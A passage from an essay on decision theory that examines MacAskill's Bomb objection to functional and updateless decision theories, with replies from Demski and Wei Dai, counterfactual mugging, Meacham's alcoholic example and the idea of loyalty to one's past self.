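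| Take Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, no cost | Almost exactly $100 |

If V is $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost far below a cent. Taking Right is the better policy only if V is above about $10²⁶. People accept much larger risks of death to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop. UEDT therefore recommends taking Left, as does UCDT if its intervention comes before the prediction. If the intervention comes later, UCDT recommends taking Right.

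MacAskill is criticizing FDT, which also recommends Left. He finds this worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends, since both recommend Right. He also says it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. He adds that a similar principle would cover agents that are nearly certain.

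Leaving the thousand beside a full box also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Advocates of updateless theories have already rejected that principle, so naming it will not change their minds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses the transparent boxes to argue against FDT. An agent that sees both sums would get both by taking both, but under FDT it must consider what would happen if FDT's correct recommendation were different.

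Still, Bomb adds a difficulty that the transparent boxes lack. With the transparent boxes, an agent that leaves the $1,000 usually gets a million, and it can regard the lost $1,000 as the price of being the kind of agent that does. In Bomb, an agent whose policy is to take Left sees a bomb there only if the predictor made a mistake. The policy has then already failed to bring the benefit that justified it, and following it means dying to save $100.

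### Replies to Bomb

In his comment, Demski defends the verdict by asking how the agent came to be in front of the bomb. He holds that a decision problem should include a well-specified account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they deal with that whole process. The problem stipulates the predictor's error rate, which implies that most agents who would take Left never see a bomb. If 10²⁴ such agents went through the process, about one would burn and the others would each save $100.

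The unlucky agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, and in MacAskill's story there are no other agents whose savings could make up for its death. Some defenders compare it to a gambler who accepted a very good bet, lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and then complained that the bet was irrational, but that gambler has nothing left to decide. Demski's principle is a way to rate the policy, and it doesn't by itself show that this agent should act on the rating.

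*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) emphasises that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, which is why an agent that would take Left almost never sees a bomb. But an agent that sees a bomb and still takes Left is in the rare case where the prediction was wrong.

Another response is to doubt the story. In a real case, it would be far more likely that the note was a lie than that such a predictor had erred. Let m be the prior probability that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left whatever she expects. If we ignore the genuine predictor's tiny error rate, taking Left is the better policy only if m × V is below $100. With V at $10 million, m must be below 1 in 100,000. Few people would be that sure of a stranger's powers, so with a realistic prior, the updateless theories would recommend Right as well. This may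 explain part of the horror people feel at taking Left, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that the agent has no such doubts.

### An agent that cares only about itself

MacAskill says the predictor ran a simulation of the agent. In another comment under MacAskill's post, Wei Dai points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees.

Any agent that sees an empty Left box takes it, so the predictor leaves Left empty unless she makes a mistake. An agent that finds a bomb there knows that she made one, and its response to the bomb played no part in her prediction. The best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. Updateless decision theory recommends this policy, so on this reading it does not conflict with intuition.

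If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether it is simulated or real. If it cares only about what happens to itself, its choice matters to it only if it is real, and in that case taking Left will burn it to death. So it should take Right.

Dai thinks this version of Bomb is a successful objection to his own theory, at least as a theory for humans. Updateless decision theory assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks one of the people in it as "me". The simulated agent must therefore care about the real one's $100 as much as the real one does. But people plausibly do care about themselves in particular, which the theory leaves out. Dai sees less of a problem for AI systems because he sees no point in giving them such values.

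Even a selfish agent would want to commit to taking Left if it could before opening its eyes. But it can argue that it made no such commitment, and that taking Right is now rational given its values. Dai says he isn't sure how to reply, unless someone can show that selfish values are mistaken.

The same difficulty affects counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that cares only about its own branch has no interest in what Omega would have given it on heads. An earlier self that didn't yet know its branch would have cared about both branches. To follow that earlier self, the agent must set aside its present concerns as well as its present evidence.

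### Policies that the agent won't carry out

So far, we have assumed that the agent will do whatever its policy prescribes. This assumption matters in Meacham's example of an alcoholic deciding whether to go to a bar. Under his cohesive theories, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to her, going to the bar and staying sober is worth 10, and going and drinking is worth −100.

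If the chance that she will drink there is d, however, going is really worth

10(1 − d) − 100d = 10 − 110d

which is negative when d is above 1/11, or about 9%. She expects to drink, so she should stay at home. Following part of a plan can be worse than ignoring the plan altogether. When Meacham tests whether a theory recommends itself, he excludes agents who think they may well depart from it, because the test compares theories on the assumption that people stick to them.

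One could repair the method by removing "go and stay sober" from the available policies, which leaves staying at home as the best one. But an agent in front of a full box could use the same move to reject any advice it dislikes, by saying it knows it will take both boxes and so can't leave the thousand. To prevent this, we need to distinguish what an agent can't do from what it merely expects not to do. Perhaps the alcoholic would drink even if she tried hard not to, whereas nothing stops the agent from leaving the thousand if it decides to.

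The distinction is clearer for programs than for people. A program's policy is what it will do on each input, but a person may sincerely resolve to leave the thousand and then take it when she sees it. Omega predicts what people will do, so it won't fill the box for someone whose resolution will fail. Someone who knows she is prone to break such resolutions therefore has less reason to expect a committed agent's results.

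### Loyalty to one's past self

MacAskill thinks we can keep most of what is attractive about these theories by evaluating acts and dispositions separately. Under his "global" version of CDT, we judge anything we evaluate by whether it maximises expected utility. It is then right to be the kind of person who pays the driver, but paying is still the wrong act. He points out that the best disposition also depends on the surroundings: if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, almost any other disposition would be better.

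The remaining dispute is about more than the word "rational". Both sides agree that the hitchhiker should be someone who pays, and if he is, he will pay. But they disagree about cases where the agent had no chance to acquire the disposition in time. In counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. Becoming someone who pays would now only cost it money, so under global CDT it should not do so unless similar games lie ahead. Under the updateless theories, the agent should still pay.

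Another proposal keeps the updateless advice but does not present it as a theory of rational choice. On this view, EDT or CDT can be right about which acts are rational, and a separate theory describes what one's past self would have wanted to bind one to do. The agent makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on, it pays drivers out of loyalty to its past self, much as someone gets up early because they decided to the night before, and it can do so while admitting that paying is irrational.

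This makes some of the conduct easier to understand. Someone who takes Left in Bomb is keeping to a plan that has turned out very badly for her, and she need not believe that she can change the past. Whether anyone could actually take Left is a psychological question.

The general commitment requires more than an agent's present interests support, though it can seem too obviously good to need an argument. A follower of CDT has no reason to commit to one-boxing when the predictor has already read his code, but the general commitment requires him to one-box in that case too, which costs him $1,000. Its defenders answer that hardly anyone has ever been able to predict humans in enough detail for this to matter. That is a fair answer for people, but it doesn't apply to a program whose code someone else already has.

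Loyalty also requires someone to be loyal to. The hitchhiker in the city can remember being in the desert, desperate for the driver to trust him. But an agent in front of a full box may have no past self that ever thought about Omega, and if it reasons from ur-priors, no one ever held exactly those beliefs. It would then be loyal only to the result of a calculation. If it doubts that the calculation should guide its choice, this loyalty gives it no further reason to leave the thousand.
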